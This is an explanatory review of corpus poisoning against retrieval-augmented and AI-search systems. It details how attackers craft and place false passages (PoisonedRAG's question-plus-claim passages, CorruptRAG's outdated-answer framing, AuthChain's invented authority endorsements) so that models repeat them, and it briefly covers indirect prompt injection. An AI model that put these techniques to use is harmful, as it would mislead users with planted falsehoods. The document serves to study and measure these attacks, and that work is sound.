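# Poisoning a retrieval corpus with machine-written text: edits to the corpus and posts on public websites

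## How systems answer from retrieved text, and what it means to poison the corpus

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Software first fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, then gives them to the model along with the question. The corpus may be a saved copy of Wikipedia, a firm's internal files or the public web. Developers adopted RAG to give models current text to work from, because a model on its own has no information about events after its training and sometimes produces fluent statements with no basis in fact.

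Because the system answers from retrieved text, anyone who can write to the corpus can influence the answers without changing the model. Corpus poisoning is deliberately placing false or slanted text in the corpus so that the system repeats it.

### One question, from documents to answer

The Veldry is a hypothetical water-filter jug that removes the taste of chlorine but not lead. A user asks a RAG system whether the Veldry removes lead from tap water.

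Before a user asks a question, the operator's software splits each document into passages of a few sentences or a few paragraphs, because a whole document would be long and mostly irrelevant to any one question. The software then builds an index of the passages, usually of one of two types.

A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. BM25, the standard scoring formula, raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question, weights rare words more than common ones, and adjusts for the passage's length. Here, "Veldry" and "lead" would count for a lot and "does" for almost nothing. This method can underrate a passage that answers the question in different words. If a passage says that heavy metals pass through the jug, the word "lead" in the question adds nothing to its score.

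A vector index gets around this. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar lists. When the question comes in, an encoder turns that into a list as well, and the retriever (the component that ranks passages) compares the two. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, write the comparison as

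sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

where q is the question, p a passage, and E_q and E_p the encoders for each. The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The retriever sorts the passages by this score and returns the k highest, the "top k". The operator chooses k, and it is small. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set it to 5 by default, with a corpus of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. Five texts reach the model. The other 2.68 million have no bearing on that answer.

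Finally the software puts the question and the five passages into a prompt, along with an instruction to answer from them. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), sums up the procedure as

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here D is the corpus, R(q, D) is the top k passages for question q, P is the instruction, F is the model and y is the answer. To affect the answer, an attacker who can change only D has to get the change into R(q, D). Even then, facts the model learned in training may lead it to a different answer from the one the attacker wants.

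### Three kinds of corpus

Much of the research uses a frozen copy of Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues used three question sets in their experiments. Two come with such a copy, and the third comes with 8,841,823 texts from web documents. An edit to Wikipedia doesn't affect a frozen copy until the operator takes a new one. For the same reason, a false sentence that was on the page on copying day stays in the copy after Wikipedia's editors remove it.

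A company's document store holds files such as manuals, policies and support tickets, and it changes whenever somebody adds a file and the software indexes it. Outsiders usually cannot write to it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that research on RAG poisoning tends to assume write access, which they call "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores". Zou and colleagues consider an insider as the attacker on a company's store.

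On the live web, by contrast, anyone can publish a page, but the AI system finds pages through a search engine, and no author can be sure the engine will return a given page, however relevant it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that this difficulty alone supports a search-optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

### What AI search actually reads

In AI search, a chatbot or research agent searches the live web and writes an answer with cited sources. Developers disclose little about how these systems work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question as search queries, and a search service returns candidate pages. A second ranking model, the reranker, scores the pages again for relevance and credibility, and the language model writes its answer from those that remain.

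For each result, the search service first returns a title, an address and a snippet of the page's text, which was about 25 words long in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Software then has to fetch the page itself, strip out the menus and other clutter, and cut the rest into passages, as *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) describes. The median desktop page is now about 3 megabytes, and the relevant passage is typically a few kilobytes of that.

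Models often answer from search snippets without opening the pages. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed since its training. Using its own web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched. In one of these cases, it ran a single search that returned 18 results, then confirmed that Alex Chriss ran PayPal, five months after a successor had taken over. The researchers then gave seven model configurations the same ten results per question. The share of snippet-only cases ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%, and Luna's fell to 9.9%, so the search set-up seems to matter as well as the model. Across the seven configurations, snippet-only answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. A poisoner's false sentence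 may therefore go straight into the answer if it appears in the snippet, but may never reach the model if it is further down the page.

Systems differ a good deal in how much of a page they read. The test agent in *LongSearchEval* (2026) gets titles and addresses but no snippets, and must use separate tools to open and read pages. Search-R1, an open-source agent that *Needle in the Web* (2025) examines, cuts each page into pieces and passes on only those that contain some of the snippet. Websites can also limit what systems read. Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so by default the three open systems that Zhang and colleagues attacked got only snippets from it.

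A search service that fetches a page may read only part of it, and may later answer from an outdated copy. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, served coded test pages from their own websites to commercial AI search services in autumn 2026. No service read text that appears only after a page's JavaScript runs, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept fetched pages and reused them for other users' questions, so an answer could reflect an old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. Suppose someone adds a false sentence about the Veldry to a forum page and a moderator deletes it an hour later. If a service fetched the page during that hour, the sentence could still appear in answers that evening.

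Unlike a chatbot that runs one search, a deep-research agent breaks a question into parts, issues many searches of its own, and writes a long report with sources. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples; STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink are open systems that researchers can inspect. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through the three open systems, using the same search service for each. STORM collected an average of 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. STORM then joins the text and cuts it off at 4,000 words. OmniThink instead splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to each section of its report, which is the same top-k procedure applied to pages fetched minutes earlier. An outsider cannot know how the agent will word its searches, but every extra search is another chance for a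 given page to come up.

### Corpus poisoning and its neighbours

Zhong and colleagues (2023) used "corpus poisoning" to mean inserting a small number of passages so that a retriever would return them for many different questions. The passages were largely unnatural strings of words, optimized to rank highly. Later work kept the name and added a harder requirement, that the text also change what the model writes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place the attack before retrieval in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Because the attacker inserts the text before the question is asked, it can affect many questions and many users. A planted passage is text inserted this way, and a target question is one whose answer the attacker wants to change. The attacker may add the passage to a collection that the system is known to index, or post it publicly and wait for the system to pick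 it up.

Suppose an attacker wants people to believe that the Veldry water filter removes lead. The attacker adds a paragraph to a wiki article on water filters, claiming that a laboratory measured a 95% drop in lead. The retriever returns the paragraph and the model repeats the claim. The attack changes neither the model nor the retriever. Once an editor deletes the paragraph and the index is updated, the system can no longer retrieve it.

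Training-data poisoning puts the same claim into text that a developer later uses to train a model. The claim is then stored in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned, and the model may assert it without a search. Deleting the source page after training does not remove the claim from the model. Zou and colleagues note that this attack is difficult in practice because many RAG systems use a model or retriever released by a large company, and compromising one of those is hard. A single web page can poison both retrieval and training if a search engine indexes it this week and a developer collects it for training next year.

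In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction on a page for any model that reads it, such as a command to recommend the Veldry. The page need not mention lead, and the attack works only if the model obeys text that it ought to treat as source material. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions reliably and with few false alarms. A false claim about a filter contains no instruction to detect and looks like any other claim about a filter. Tran and colleagues observe that the same injected documents may serve either attack, as misleading evidence or as a carrier for instructions.

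Ordinary search optimization is the hardest of the three to distinguish from corpus poisoning. In this case, the Veldry's maker puts the claim about lead on its own website, under its own name, and works on the page's title, wording and incoming links so that search engines rank it higher for human readers. This is false advertising. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer version aimed at AI answers. Liu and colleagues describe it as services that raise a client's visibility in those answers through content production, coordinated publishing and monitoring. Promoting the jug's real effect on chlorine this way is marketing, but publishing the claim about lead so that AI search will repeat it, perhaps as a dozen posts by apparent customers, is corpus poisoning, even though the techniques may be the same. It is seldom possible to tell the two apart from the page alone, and Liu and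 colleagues warn against labelling any single page as paid GEO without outside evidence.

### Measuring success

Between the planted paragraph and a misled user several things have to happen, and researchers count different ones, sometimes under the same name.

| Measure | Source | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Zhong and colleagues | At least one planted passage is in the top k |
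| Attack success rate | Zou and colleagues | The answer contains the attacker's chosen answer |
| Return exposure | Zhang and colleagues | The search returns the planted text to the system |
| Target citation | Zhang and colleagues | The report cites the page that carries it |
| Target mention | Zhang and colleagues | The report names the thing the attacker is promoting |
| Cite rate | Liu and colleagues | The answer cites at least one planted page |
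| Marker appearance rate | Liu and colleagues | The answer contains a phrase or figure unique to the planted pages |

The first two rows are not comparable. A retriever could return planted passages for every question, and score 100% on the first measure, while the model used none of them. The second measure, the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, is stricter and more useful. Zou and colleagues compute it by checking whether the reply contains the chosen answer as a string of text. This is crude, because a reply that quotes the false answer in order to reject it counts as a success. They also judged replies by hand, and the two counts never differed by more than eight percentage points. String matching suits questions with a short factual answer but is of little use for a ten-page report.

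For reports, Zhang and colleagues keep exposure apart from what follows it. They saw no mention of the promoted item in any run where the planted text had not reached the agent, so the overall rate is a product:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

Suppose the Veldry paragraph reaches the agent in 60 runs out of 100, and 30 reports recommend the jug for lead. The attack then succeeds in 30% of all runs, and in 50% of the runs where the paragraph reached the agent. An experiment that gives the planted passage directly to the model measures only the 50% rate, so its results will look more alarming than those of an experiment where the passage has to be found through a search engine.

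A citation shows only that the system attached a page's address to its answer. The system may cite the doctored wiki article for a sentence about chlorine and not mention lead. It may also cite a page that contradicts its answer, which happened in 6.4% of the snippet-only answers that Walters and colleagues graded for this. In one test by Liu and colleagues with an invented product, AI search platforms cited the planted articles in 36.4% of answers, counting from the first citation onwards, but repeated the articles' distinctive claims in only 4.7%.

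*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) treats whether a page is cited and how much of it shows up in the answer as separate outcomes. In its data, Perplexity cited an average of 16.35 sources per prompt and ChatGPT 6.88. But on a scale of how strongly a cited page shows up in the answer, ChatGPT's sources averaged 0.27 and Perplexity's 0.06. The scale is based on features such as shared wording and how early the answer refers to the page, so it measures resemblance and cannot prove that the page influenced the answer.

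A missing citation is also weak evidence that the model didn't read a page. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited roughly ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four, and Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of answers. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the proportions have probably changed, but someone who sees only the citations still cannot tell what else the model read. Experimenters therefore put markers in their planted text, such as a made-up number that appears nowhere else. If the 95% from the wiki paragraph appears in an answer about the Veldry, the paragraph reached the model, whether or not the answer cites it.

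## Two routes: editing indexed documents and posting where text will be collected

An attacker must get a false paragraph about the Veldry into the corpus before it can reach a model. On the active route, the attacker changes or adds documents in a store or wiki they know the system indexes. On the passive route, the attacker publishes on a public site and relies on the system, or its search engine, to collect the text.

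The two routes differ in how the text gets from the site into the corpus. Suppose a consumer group runs a chatbot on a complete copy of a wiki about household goods. Any sentence in the wiki on indexing day is then in the corpus too. A forum post may not get in, because a crawler, the program that fetches pages for a search engine, has to find it, and the engine has to rank it above most other pages on the subject. The same edit can therefore be active against one system and passive against another. Changing a Wikipedia article is active against a chatbot whose operator loads all of Wikipedia, but passive against AI search, because the change has no effect until a search engine fetches the new version and returns it.

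Research on prompt injection uses "active" and "passive" in another sense. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) call a method passive if it relies on retrieval to deliver the attacker's text, for instance from a web page, a social media post or a file that a document-search plugin reads. Their active methods send the text to the model, for example in an email that an AI assistant processes. By their definition, both routes into a retrieval corpus are passive.

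### Hard cases

Zhang and colleagues study an attack that adds a comment to a page AI search already returns, such as a forum thread. They look for pages that keep coming up across many questions on one topic, then add a short text to one of them. In their tests, OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. This route is passive even though the attacker knows that the system reads the page, because the new comment can affect the answer only if the search engine collects the page again and passes on the part that contains it. The large advantage of this route is that the search engine has already returned the page for earlier questions.

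Adding **a new wiki article** is active if the operator indexes the whole wiki. It is probably weaker than editing an existing article, where the false sentence can share a passage with text that already matches people's questions. Threat models in this field seldom distinguish the two. Tran and colleagues call "insert-only access" the realistic assumption, meaning that the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete any. *InceptionRAG* (2026) also rules out changing existing documents, although it gives Wikipedia editing as an example of how the attacker gains access. A Wikipedia editor can delete the sentence saying that the Veldry leaves lead in the water, so insert-only experiments may understate what wiki editors can do.

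An attacker can actively poison the corpus by editing a wiki page, but must wait for the edit to reach the system through a later data dump. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and publishes complete copies, called dumps, instead. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), the English edition produces one on the 1st and 20th of each month. The edit has to be on the page when the dump software gets to that article, and the operator then has to load that dump rather than an older one. Researchers, at least, often use old dumps. For example, *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021) took its passages from an August 2019 dump.

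An attacker can publish a page on their own domain, where no moderator can remove it. This route is passive, because a search engine may never return the page. Liu and colleagues published five matched pairs of articles, with one article in each pair on a site that AI search often cites and the other on a site it rarely or never cites. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site produced the first citation or marker. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week, though they might have with a longer wait.

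**Putting a file on a shared drive** is an active route if the firm's assistant indexes the drive. An employee needs no hacking skill to do this, only the access that comes with the job. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which finds the nearest embeddings in an index, keeps no record of who owns a document or who may write one. Unless the surrounding software adds such controls, the search treats an intern's note about the Veldry the same as the laboratory's test report.

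**A model's error republished in good faith.** A blogger asks a chatbot about the Veldry, gets a wrong answer and publishes it, believing it is true. The claim then spreads exactly as it would in a passive attack, but this is not corpus poisoning because nobody intended to deceive. A false claim in an AI answer is therefore not by itself evidence of an attack. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) compared the effects of unintended and deliberate errors. GPT-3.5 wrote documents for 1,500 test questions, in one condition simply to answer them and in another to support a false answer chosen beforehand. When added to a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, the first set reduced the best system's accuracy by 5% in relative terms and the second by 14%. On questions about Covid news, the reductions were 15% and 34%. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a current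 model would probably make fewer unintended errors on such questions.

### Four premises

The argument that poisoning is feasible assumes that the attacker can place the text, that it survives until the system collects it, that the system returns it for the target question, and that the model repeats it. Zou and colleagues call the last two the "retrieval condition" and the "generation condition". There is a serious objection to each assumption, and the experiments and recorded cases in the sections below test them.

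Papers usually defend the assumption that an attacker can place text in the corpus by pointing to open sources. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls the assumption realistic because many systems draw on sites that users can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) adds customer-service records, which an outsider could presumably add to by sending a complaint. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds company wikis and material imported from third parties. One objection is that these examples show only that some corpora are open. A hospital that indexes only its own approved guidelines isn't exposed to text that outsiders post on Reddit. Public sites have barriers too. Liu and colleagues tried to register and post on 22 platforms connected with frequently cited domains, and found low or medium barriers to both steps on 15 of them. Toutiao,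 a Chinese news platform, required at least 1,000 followers first, and Yahoo took articles only from partner media.

Planted text may be removed before it is collected, but clean-up is uneven. Wikipedia editors often undo vandalism within minutes, and forum moderators delete spam. However, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit, in 18 months of English Wikipedia edits up to June 2022. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how long their text would last on a real site. The text only has to last until collection. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their test articles after the eleventh day. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, was still citing the deleted articles about an invented concept on day 15, when the measurements stopped.

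The same Wikipedia study also estimated the chance of getting a false edit into a dump. If an attacker made one well-timed edit to every article, at least 6.5% of the edits would still be there when the dump software copied the articles. The researchers calculated this from edit logs, without changing Wikipedia. The figure leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, which would lower it, and repeated attempts, which would raise it. Zou and colleagues cite it as showing that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than a poisoner needs. But someone who wants to change the answer about the Veldry needs to edit one particular article. For them, 6.5% is closer to the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is low even allowing for a conservative estimate.

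Laboratory set-ups can make an attack look more effective than it is, most of all at the retrieval stage, because a planted passage has to outrank everything else in the corpus. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. Their main experiment indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so the planted documents made up nearly half of what the retriever could choose from. They warn that their main results do not represent a search of the full corpus. Zou and colleagues searched all 2.68 million texts, planted five per question, and still got the false answer 97% of the time. The size of a corpus may therefore be a weaker defence than it seems, at least in a fixed collection. The live web is harder to attack, since the attacker also has to get past a commercial search engine's ranking.

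The type of retriever also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, had a language model rewrite correct documents to include errors. With BM25, the keyword formula, these rewrites produced no false answers when they made up 5% to 20% of the material, and 1.1% false answers when they made up 30%. In the 2023 study of misinformation pollution, by contrast, deliberate falsehoods cut accuracy by 20% to 87% with BM25 and by 14% to 54% with a vector index. The largest fall came from documents that restated the false answer ten times in slightly different words, which gives a keyword index many matches. Kumar and colleagues say their rewrites may be weaker than a real attacker's text, so their result is better read as a failure of one kind of planted text than as evidence that keyword search protects against poisoning.

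A model that receives the planted passage may not repeat its claims, because it also receives other passages and can draw on its training. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between topics. STORM's reports always named a fictional roadside-assistance service when it received their text about the service, but never named an unknown cryptocurrency when it received similar text about that. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only about 16 questions per topic, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

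### The chance of success as a product

An attack succeeds only if all four things happen, so its chance of success is

Pr[success] = Pr[placed] × Pr[collected | placed] × Pr[returned | collected] × Pr[repeated | returned]

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that the system or its search engine collects the text, given that the attacker has placed it. Because each factor counts only the cases that passed the previous step, the formula does not require the steps to be independent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses a product of the same form for attacks on the notes that AI agents keep between sessions, multiplying the rates at which a false note is stored, is retrieved and affects the output. Zhang and colleagues' formula for exposure and mention covers the last two factors of this one. When they altered one page, the text reached Co-STORM in 60.6% of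 runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs named the promoted item, which is 30.7% of all runs.

Now take a full example, with invented numbers. An attacker tries to add the false claim about lead to an article in the household-goods wiki. The chance that the wiki accepts the edit is 0.9. The chance that the edit is still there when the chatbot's software next copies the wiki is 0.5. The retriever returns the passage for the target question with probability 0.6, and the model then repeats the claim with probability 0.5:

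0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.135, or 13.5%

No single step looks very difficult, but the attack fails about six times out of seven. The other two rows of the table, whose numbers are also invented, show how the difficulty changes with the route.

| Invented case | Placed | Collected | Returned | Repeated | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active: edit to a public wiki that a chatbot indexes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
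| Active: outsider's file in a company's document store | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Passive: new forum post, found through AI search | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.6% |

The hard step with a private store is getting a file into it. After that, perhaps nobody will look at the file again. If the attacker is an employee who can save it to the drive, the chance of success rises from 1.5% to 30%. A public wiki is easy to edit, but the edit has to survive until the next copy is made. A forum post is easy to publish and may stay up for years, but it has to be among the few pages that a search engine returns for a question whose wording the attacker can't see. I kept the last factor the same in every row because the route affects it least, although a system that gives more weight to trusted sites would treat a wiki and a forum differently.

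Many laboratory studies set the first two factors to 1. Pan and colleagues put false versions of Wikipedia passages directly into a corpus of a million real ones. When the falsehoods targeted the test questions, the best of five systems fell from 62.3% exactly correct answers to 29.5%. Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker can insert texts, as does *ShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence. Lu and colleagues call their set-up "a controlled corpus-write threat model" and leave open whether any real deployment grants such access. Even Zhang and colleagues, who criticize the assumption, inserted their text into search results on their way to the agent, because they considered it unethical to post it on the live web.

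This is a sensible way to study retrievers and models, but it gives a conditional probability, which readers can easily mistake for the chance that a real attack would work. In the wiki example, an experimenter who inserted the passage by hand would report 30% instead of 13.5%. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) criticizes prompt injection tests that also skip retrieval and reranking. Skipping those steps in the wiki example would raise the figure to 50%.

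Liu and colleagues' experiment on live websites comes closer to measuring the whole process, from posting an article to its appearing in an answer. They posted 27 articles on nine platforms and questioned ten AI search services for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained one of their markers. They had picked platforms that would accept their posts and that AI search already favoured, so someone who picked platforms at random would probably do worse.

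The product is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attackers can try again. Ten independent attempts at 13.5% each would give a 77% chance of at least one success, but real attempts are not independent. A moderator who spots one post about the Veldry may delete the rest, and a retriever that does not return one copy will probably not return the others. Liu and colleagues posted different numbers of articles on Sohu, a Chinese media platform, and counted 24 citations for a topic with one article and 128 for a topic with 20. Citations rose about fivefold with 20 times as many articles, but each number of articles went with a different invented topic, so part of the increase may come from the topics themselves.

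## What a planted passage must do to change an answer

Once the false paragraph about the Veldry is in the corpus, it changes an answer only if the retriever returns it and the model repeats its claim. Zou and colleagues designed their attack, PoisonedRAG, to meet both conditions. Later researchers have mostly tried to meet them with fewer passages or against better-protected systems.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

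In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses M target questions, q₁ to q_M, and a false answer aᵢ for each. They then plant N passages per question. G stands for all M × N planted passages together, and D ∪ G for the corpus after the attacker has added them. In the notation of the earlier formula, y = F(q, R(q, D), P), the attacker wants the G that maximizes

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ G), P) = aᵢ ]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the model gives the false answer to question i and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

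Solving this directly would take access to the corpus and to the model's parameters. The attacker in PoisonedRAG has neither, and cannot even put questions to the model. Zou and colleagues therefore set two simpler conditions for each planted passage p:

Retrieval condition: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ G)

Generation condition: F(q, {p}, P) = a

The planted passage p has to be among the top k passages retrieved, and the model has to give the false answer when p is the only passage it receives. The second requirement, the generation condition, doesn't account for the other retrieved passages, so a passage that produces the false answer on its own may fail beside four others that contradict it.

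The two conditions can conflict. A question is most similar to itself, so Zou and colleagues tried planting copies of the question alone. On Natural Questions, the copies took all of the top five places, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time because the copies contained no answer to repeat. Short false statements took slightly under half of the places, but the model gave the false answer for 69% of the questions.

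PoisonedRAG joins two parts into one passage, p = s ⊕ i, where ⊕ means placing one text after the other. The part i contains the false answer and is about 30 words long, written by a language model. The attacker tests it by asking a model the question with i as the only source, and requests another version if the model does not give the false answer. This took between one and three requests on average. The part s is meant to raise the passage's rank. For the Veldry, i would be a sentence or two claiming that the jug removes lead, and s would be the user's question.

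Copying the question is the method for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever, which researchers call the black-box setting. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can calculate which words in s bring the passage closer to the question:

s = argmax over s′ of sim(q, s′ ⊕ i)

The attacker searches for the s′ that gives the highest similarity score. This assumes access to the retriever, which is realistic for some systems because operators often use public retrievers. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example, comes with one by default. The search took about 26 seconds per passage.

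Zou and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from each of three sets, with five planted passages per question. HotpotQA's questions require the system to combine facts from several documents. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2:

| Question set | Genuine texts in the corpus | Correct answers with no attack | False answers, retriever unknown | False answers, retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
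| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

With seven other models, including GPT-4, the black-box version succeeded for 88% to 98% of questions. Knowing the retriever barely helped here, because a copy of the question already ranks about as high as a text can. Using that knowledge may even hurt the attack somewhat, since the calculated words make the passage harder to read.

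A huge corpus gave so little protection for the same reason. Extra texts matter only if some of them resemble the question more closely than a planted passage that opens with it. When Zou and colleagues used a complete Wikipedia dump, cut into 21,015,324 passages, the black-box attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions. The retriever returned planted passages for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of those answers changed, so an attacker needs new passages for every fact they want to falsify.

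The 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues met only the retrieval condition. When Zou and colleagues retested it on Natural Questions, its optimized, garbled passages took 99% of the top-five places but produced the chosen answer only 1% of the time. In a small study in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), reviewers rated only 12% of such passages as likely to survive a review, compared with 78% of the fluent passages from a newer attack. The older attack is now mainly of historical interest, for showing that a retriever can give its highest scores to meaningless text.

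### Five places

The 97% result depends heavily on the choice of five planted passages for a system that reads five. If the attacker plants N passages and all of them outrank the genuine ones, the number of places left for genuine text is

k − min(N, k)

With k = 5 and N = 5, no places remain for genuine passages, so the model receives no passage with the true answer and can rely only on its training. With N = 1, four places remain. In practice, PoisonedRAG's passages took an average of 4.8 of the five places on Natural Questions, all five on HotpotQA, and about 4.5 on MS-MARCO, where the attack also succeeded least often.

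Zou and colleagues measured the effect of competition by varying how many of the five passages were planted. These are the success rates for the black-box version:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One of their failed attempts concerned the carol "What Child Is This?". The planted passage named John Newton as the carol's writer. The top five retrieved passages also included a genuine one naming William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

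One planted passage wins about half the time against four others, probably in part because the four do not all state the true answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* examined the top five passages retrieved for 50 questions from Natural Questions with no attack, using GPT-4o-mini to judge each passage. Most questions had fewer than three passages that supported the correct answer, and only a few had four. The other passages were on a related subject but did not settle the question. A single planted passage about the Veldry might therefore compete with one test report on lead and three pages about chlorine and the price of cartridges.

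This also limits what an operator gains by giving the model more passages. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages to 50 and kept five planted ones, the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Presumably many of the other 45 passages were irrelevant to the answer, so the planted ones were still a large share of the relevant passages.

Later papers used PoisonedRAG as a baseline but allowed it only one passage per question, which makes the attack weaker. On Natural Questions, *Practical Poisoning Attacks* reported success rates of 52% to 69% with four GPT models. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, reported 44% to 67% with six models, and Lu and colleagues reported 30% to 46% with four small ones. Qian used a stricter test, in which GPT-4 judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim, and got 48.2%. The models and corpora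 differed, but all of the results are far below 97%. About half is a fairer estimate of this method's success rate when true passages are present.

### Outweighing the true passages with one document

*Practical Poisoning Attacks* argues that planting five passages for each question is expensive and likely to attract attention. Its attack, CorruptRAG, and those of two other groups therefore use a single document meant to prevail over genuine ones. In all three, the attacker has no access to the retriever, so the document's wording has to match the question closely enough to be retrieved. Its content then has to outweigh the genuine passages.

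CorruptRAG's passage opens with the question, describes the true answer as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. For the Veldry, it would mention reports that the jug leaves lead in the water and describe them as old. This exploits the fact that language models tend to favour recent information. The genuine passages also help the attacker, because they now look like the outdated sources that the planted passage mentions. The attacker has to know the true answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

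The simplest version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template, which changes the answer to the targeted question but has little effect on other questions. If the target is "Which century do we live in?", the system still answers correctly when someone asks "Do we live in the 19th century?" A second version has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose, so that the false claim also affects related questions.

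Chang and colleagues' AuthChain attack tries to produce one document that answers the question more completely than any genuine passage. A language model lists the people, places and things in the question and the relations between them. Another step checks that the draft document covers every relation and sends it back if anything is missing. In a real corpus, the evidence is often split between passages, such as one on the jug's cartridge and another on which cartridges remove lead. The planted document connects the two. AuthChain then adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

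Both parts contribute. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, *One Shot Dominance* reports 64% success for the chain of evidence alone, 48% for the endorsement alone and 81% for the two together. The endorsement alone did worse partly because it was retrieved less often, reaching the top five for 65% of the questions, compared with 94% for the full document.

ToxicRAG, by Lu and colleagues, uses a longer document that explains why the old answer is out of date, whereas CorruptRAG only asserts that it is. The document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and names several authorities that have supposedly adopted the new one. For the Veldry, the events might be a redesigned cartridge and a new round of tests, and the authorities might be a list of laboratories. The number of authorities seems to matter little, since the success rate hardly changed between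 5 and 25 of them.

Lu and colleagues tested all of these attacks together, so their results can be compared with those that each attack's designers obtained. All figures are for Natural Questions with one planted document, and each range covers several models.

| Attack | Designers' own test | Retest by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89–97% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85–95% | 73–77% |
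| AuthChain | 74–81% | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | – |

The template version's success rate falls by almost half in the retest. Lu and colleagues used small Llama and Qwen models instead of GPT models. They also had a language model judge whether the answer adopted the false claim, whereas the designers had counted matching text. Either change could explain the fall. Their corpus was tiny, as the previous section described. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. ToxicRAG's lead of five to nine percentage points over AuthChain is therefore weak evidence that it is the better attack. There is stronger evidence that a coherent document does better than a bare template, at least for small models.

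The most direct evidence on competition comes from an experiment in *One Shot Dominance*. It used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents. The researchers took genuine documents, replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and mixed them with correct documents in different proportions. They then repeated the test with AuthChain's claims of authority added to the false documents. These are the success rates:

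| Model | Correct documents | Plain false document | With claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

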